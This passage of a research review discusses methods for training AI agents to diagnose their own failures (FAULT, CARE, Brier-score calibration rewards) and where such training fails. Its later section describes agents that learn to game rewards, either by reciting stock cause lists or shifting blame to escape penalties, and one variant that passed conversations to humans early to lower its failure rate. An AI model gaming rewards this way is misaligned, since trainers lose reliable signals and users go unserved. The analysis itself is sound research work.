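A rising score is also poor evidence that the agent has learned the right lesson. In *Artifact-to-Capability* (Ban, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model played Gomoku, a board game won by placing five stones in a row, and stored written reflections on its games. The reflections raised the share of good moves on one set of positions from 8.0% to between 9.2% and 10.3%. But without them, about half of the model's moves were illegal because they landed on occupied points. Among legal moves alone, the reflections improved the model's choices in none of 12 comparisons. This experiment changed the agent's memory and not its weights, but a reward based on the same score would also fail to distinguish better choices from fewer illegal moves.

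### Where the right answers could come from

Trainers know the cause of a failure when they have planted the fault themselves. *Aegis* (2025) starts from runs that succeed under fixed conditions, then either alters what an agent reads or replaces a correct action with a faulty one. *AgenTracer* (2025) also plants faults in successful runs, and in failed runs it tries corrections to find the decisive step. It uses both methods to produce more than 2,000 labelled runs, then trains a small model on them to locate errors.

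Reruns can provide a reward directly, but grading one diagnosis with Canale and Soulis's score would take ten partial runs. The score could also reward an agent for compensating for a fault without finding it.

Expert labels are expensive and, as the review of Who&When showed, often doubtful. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) avoids them by learning what normal behaviour looks like from successful runs alone. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) argues that successful runs contain no examples of decisive errors, so it learns from failed runs without step labels.

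The remaining option is to score the probabilities an agent states. This still requires someone to find out which cause was real.

### Turning a diagnosis into penalties

*My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent's own diagnosis to decide which of its steps to penalise. The method responds to two weaknesses in GRPO, a common training method that has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the results. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, there is no difference to learn from. This happened in 59 to 64% of the groups of attempts in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. When the results differ, GRPO gives every step of a run the same credit, so in a failed run a sensible search gets as much blame as the mistake that followed it.

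Their method, FAULT, works as follows:

1. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads finished runs and lists the errors in each, with the type of error, the step and an exact quotation from that step. A program discards any error whose quotation doesn't appear there. The agent then learns to write diagnoses like these.
2. During reinforcement learning, the agent attempts each task eight times. After each attempt it learns the outcome and diagnoses the run three times, and the program checks the quotations again.
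3. A statistical model compares successes and failures on the same task. Types of error that are more frequent in the failures get a higher "price".
4. The program turns the errors in a run into a total penalty and divides it among the steps where they occurred.

If a run has $T$ steps and contains $n_k$ errors of type $k$, each with price $w_k$, the total penalty is

$$P = \lambda \min\left(1, \sum_k w_k \frac{n_k}{T}\right)$$

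where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalties. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 20-step run has an error with price 1 at step 8 and an error with price 0.5 at step 14. The sum is 1.5/20, or 0.075. With $\lambda = 40$, the penalty is 3, of which step 8 gets 2 and step 14 gets 1. On tasks that the agent either passes or fails, a cap keeps the penalty smaller than the reward for success, so a clumsy success still scores higher than a failure.

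An agent could try to avoid penalties by reporting fewer errors. Zhu and colleagues remove the direct incentive to do this by applying the reinforcement learning update only to the agent's actions, not to the text of its diagnoses. After the first stage, nothing therefore directly trains the agent to diagnose better, and the method mainly uses diagnosis to improve the agent's actions.

### What the penalties achieved

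The table shows results for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and in the search tasks the agent looks up answers to questions. GiGPO is a version of GRPO that also compares steps taken in similar situations, and SEED trains an agent on lessons drawn from its finished runs.

| Training | ALFWorld success | WebShop score | Search accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
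| GRPO | 49.3% | 67.8 | 39.7% |
| GRPO after learning to diagnose | 71.6% | 82.2 | 45.7% |
| GiGPO after learning to diagnose | 80.6% | 83.5 | 46.5% |
| SEED | 84.3% | 86.2 | 44.4% |
| FAULT | 91.0% | 88.5 | 43.8% |

The second row may be the most relevant to whether diagnosis can be trained. Learning to write diagnoses raised GRPO's success on ALFWorld by 22 points, before any penalty depended on them. Some of that gain may have come from the examples of successful actions that the first stage also included.

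The penalties helped most on ALFWorld, where runs last up to 30 steps, and less on WebShop, which allows 15. On the search tasks, which allow four, FAULT did worse than both other methods that started from the same diagnostic training. This makes sense if the benefit comes from finding the step that caused the failure, because in a four-step run the mistake can't be far from the end.

As a check on where the penalties fell, a separate model read 300 failed runs and marked the step it judged decisive in each. FAULT's largest penalty fell on the marked step in 82 runs, compared with 21 for GiGPO, but in most runs it still fell on a different step.

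It is less clear which parts of the method matter. A version that kept the initial penalties throughout solved 120 of the 134 test tasks, compared with 122 for the full method, even though it never penalized the most frequent error, forgetting which places the agent had already searched. Among the versions with a constant penalty strength, one that used a frozen copy of the model as its diagnoser solved 82.8% of tasks, and one whose diagnoser changed with the agent solved 79.1%. Zhu and colleagues warn that these runs aren't matched controls, but the results give little reason to think that a diagnoser has to learn alongside the agent.

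The agent's diagnoses improved modestly during reinforcement learning. The share of the teacher's broad error categories that the agent also reported rose from 66% to 71%, and the share of its reports that didn't fit the list of error types fell from 32% to 16%. Its accuracy on specific mechanisms stayed about the same. These scores measure agreement with GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be wrong about some causes.

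### A penalty for checking

One of the paper's examples shows how this kind of training could discourage diagnosis. The agent had to put a hot tomato on a side table. It tried to heat the tomato twice before reaching the microwave and once after shutting the tomato inside, but nothing happened each time. It later assumed the tomato was hot, but examined it and found it cold. It then heated the tomato properly and finished the task in 19 steps.

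The three useless attempts received 89% of the penalty, which seems right. But 10% fell on the examination, the step that exposed the agent's false belief. Zhu and colleagues present this as a sign that their method assigns blame imperfectly.

Penalizing the examination is an especially harmful error when an agent is meant to test its explanations, because the examination was a test that could tell those explanations apart. An agent that is repeatedly penalized for such tests will learn to skip them and act on its first belief. The paper doesn't report how often this happens, and one hand-picked case can't show how common it is. A trainer could count the penalties on steps whose results led the agent to change its mind, and perhaps exempt those steps.

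FAULT also attributes every failure to the agent's steps. This suits a simulated kitchen in which the microwave always works, but in a real system the tool itself may have failed.

### Keeping broken tools out of the lesson

Suppose a refund tool sometimes reports that it has paid a customer when it hasn't. The agent tells the customer the refund was paid, the customer complains, and a reviewer marks the conversation as a failure. Training on that failure may teach the agent to issue every refund twice. The agent's score goes up until engineers repair the tool, and then customers start receiving double refunds.

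*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service system for food delivery that tries to find the cause of a failure before learning from it. After a reviewer model confirms a failure, an attribution stage considers five types of cause: the model's behaviour, its instructions, the tools and surrounding software, the reviewer itself, and infrastructure problems such as timeouts. Where feasible, it replays the conversation with only the model, only the instructions or only the tool changed. If a failed refund conversation goes well with a repaired tool and the same model, the tool was at fault.

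Only failures caused by the model become training data. Engineers repair faulty tools, and the owners of faulty instructions revise them. If the replays can't isolate one cause, the system labels the case "multi-cause" or "unknown" and holds it back. If a tool failed first and the model then made a mistake, the system sends the case for repair, because the model was working from corrupted information.

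For each remaining failure, an external model rewrites the agent's first wrong decision. It uses hindsight to identify the mistake but adds no facts that the agent couldn't have known at the time. For example, a tool reported that an order was "not picked up", and the agent told the customer that the food was still being prepared. The corrected reply can drop that claim but can't add an order status that appeared later. This should teach the agent to avoid unsupported explanations without teaching it to guess better ones.

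The agent then writes its own new reply to the same situation. The teacher is a frozen copy of the agent that can also see the diagnosis and the correction, and training moves the agent's word choices towards the teacher's. Over five rounds, the share of simulated conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, the model the agent was meant to replace. Customer satisfaction rose from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above it, though the final difference could be due to chance.

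These results don't show how much the attribution stage contributed. Jiang and colleagues didn't train a version on all failures regardless of cause, and they don't report how often the attribution was right. The surrounding software also changed between versions. The deployed agent learns to avoid mistakes but not to diagnose them, because an external model does the inspection and attribution.

Discarding every failure caused by a tool may keep the agent from learning what to do when a tool breaks, such as checking the payment record or telling the customer that the refund is unconfirmed. A separate set of training tasks with deliberately broken tools could reward those responses without rewarding workarounds.

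### Training on worked procedures

Another approach is to train a model on worked examples of a careful procedure. Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, did this for social stereotypes, a different problem from misdiagnosed failures. They took five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice and wrote each as three steps. In one technique, the model recognises a stereotype, reflects on why it may be wrong, and replaces it with a judgement based on evidence.

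Each training run used 500 such examples and 100 general ones. Training alone reduced bias modestly and inconsistently. Having the model answer and then revise it with one of the procedures worked much better. This kind of revision, with or without the training, had the top two average ranks on all three models.

A model trained only on examples about gender also became less biased on other dimensions. Raj and colleagues report that bias fell by up to 14.8% on dimensions absent from the training. By analogy, an agent trained to list and test causes for failing test suites might do the same for a failed booking. But in the Brazilian experiment, practice on diseases that cause jaundice didn't protect residents from errors about diarrhoea. The results may differ because a model can often reject a stereotype without learning anything new about the person, while choosing between two causes requires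 knowing what each would produce.

Raj and colleagues also can't tell whether the models process social information differently or have only learned to write answers that score well. They didn't test agents that act over many steps.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

A reward for correct answers alone encourages guessing, because a wrong answer costs no more than admitting ignorance. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty based on the Brier score. The model gives an answer and its confidence $q$, and receives

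$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model reports $q = p$, and it then equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

Suppose the agent gives an outdated environment a probability of 0.43 and an unreliable test 0.39. Its expected reward is 0.18 if it names the environment with a confidence of 0.43, and 0.15 if it names the test with a confidence of 0.39. If it names the environment with a confidence of 1, its expected reward falls to −0.14.

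The reward must include a term for correctness because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence in it.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions, some with relevant passages removed. Accuracy was about the same with the new reward (62.1%) as with a reward for correctness alone (63.0%), but calibration was very different.

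| Reward used in training | Prompted to analyse its uncertainty | Tokens per answer | Calibration error | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | No | 92 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness | Yes | 224 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Correctness and calibration | No | 113 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Correctness and calibration | Yes | 249 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Prompting a model to think about its uncertainty did little unless training had rewarded it for being honest. The benefit partly carried over to unfamiliar datasets, but an error of 0.21 is still large, so an agent trained this way on software failures could be badly overconfident about other kinds of failure.

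Later work varies the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states about its reasoning, and *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to state calibrated uncertainty and compares the result with a reward based on the Brier score alone. The extension closest to differential diagnosis is *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), which rewards a model for the number of correct answers in a list of three and penalises it for inaccurate confidence in each. The paper compares three approaches on DDXPlus, a medical dataset in which several diagnoses can count as correct for the same patient.

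| Trained to give | Asked for | Correct diagnoses per three answers | First answer right | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | One answer, three times | 0.65 | 0.55 | 1,378 |
| One answer | A list of three | 0.49 | 0.32 | 703 |
| A list of three | A list of three | 0.77 | 0.43 | 510 |

Training produced better lists of causes than prompting did, and used fewer tokens. But a model trained to give one answer gave a better answer than the first entry on the trained model's list. Training a model to give lists may therefore help an agent that can test the causes, but would hurt one that acts on the first entry.

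On questions with missing information, the model's list contained the right answer less than 30% of the time, yet its three confidences tended to add up to 1, leaving no probability for "something else". Training didn't correct this. Training that rewards diagnosis should probably require an entry for "something else" and include many failures whose real cause isn't on the agent's list.

### How training could go wrong

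If training rewards an agent for each plausible cause it lists, whether or not it goes on to test that cause, the agent could learn to write the same list for every failure and then do what it had already decided to do. A trainer can look for this by removing a piece of evidence to see whether the list changes, and by checking how often the agent tests anything other than its first suspicion.

An agent that diagnoses its own failures may also learn to blame whatever brings the smallest penalty, such as its tools if failures blamed on them are never penalized. CARE avoids this by having a separate model assign the blame, but one of its experiments produced a similar evasion. Jiang and colleagues trained a version to prefer corrected replies over faulty ones, and it started handing conversations to a human in the first turn. Its rate of confirmed failures was 1.88%, lower than the deployed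 model's, because it made so few decisions, but it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases.

Training on planted faults can teach an agent the wrong odds for each cause. Suppose the environment causes half of the failures in training but only a tenth of those in real use. After a test result that is three times as likely with an environment fault as with any other, an agent that has learned the training odds will put the probability of an environment fault at 0.75, when it should be 0.25. If every training run contains exactly one planted fault, the agent may also learn never to consider that a run could have two faults or none. Mixing in natural failures, double faults and successful runs should help, and the final test should use natural failures.

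Finally, training could make an agent slow at easy failures. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, writing an analysis of uncertainty more than doubled the length of an answer. If a command fails because of an obvious spelling mistake, an agent should correct it and move on. A reward that subtracts a penalty for each test would discourage needless investigation, although too large a penalty would bring back premature closure. FAULT at least didn't lengthen runs on ALFWorld. Its runs averaged 12.0 steps near the end of training, compared with 21.7 for GRPO, partly because more of them succeeded before the 30-step limit.

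### Training or a scaffold?

None of these experiments compares an agent trained to diagnose its own failures with a scaffolded agent that uses the same amount of compute. Zhu and colleagues compare FAULT with other training methods and with an untrained model, but not with an untrained model that keeps a list of causes. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* compares trained models with prompting methods, but the task is to judge finished runs. In *Debias It Yourself*, guided revision worked better than training alone, but it required a second pass through the model.

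The closest comparisons are the two tables on calibration and lists, where training beat prompting while using a similar number of tokens or fewer. Neither table includes the resources used for training, and neither involves an agent that can run tests.

Whether training or a scaffold is the better choice depends on how often failures occur, because training is a one-time cost while a scaffold adds a cost at every failure. The scaffold for diagnosing mining trucks cost $7.75 more per incident than a single agent. If a $10,000 training run made the single agent equally good, it would pay for itself after about 1,300 incidents. A team with twelve incidents would do better to keep the scaffold, which it can also change in an afternoon if the list of likely causes turns out to be wrong.
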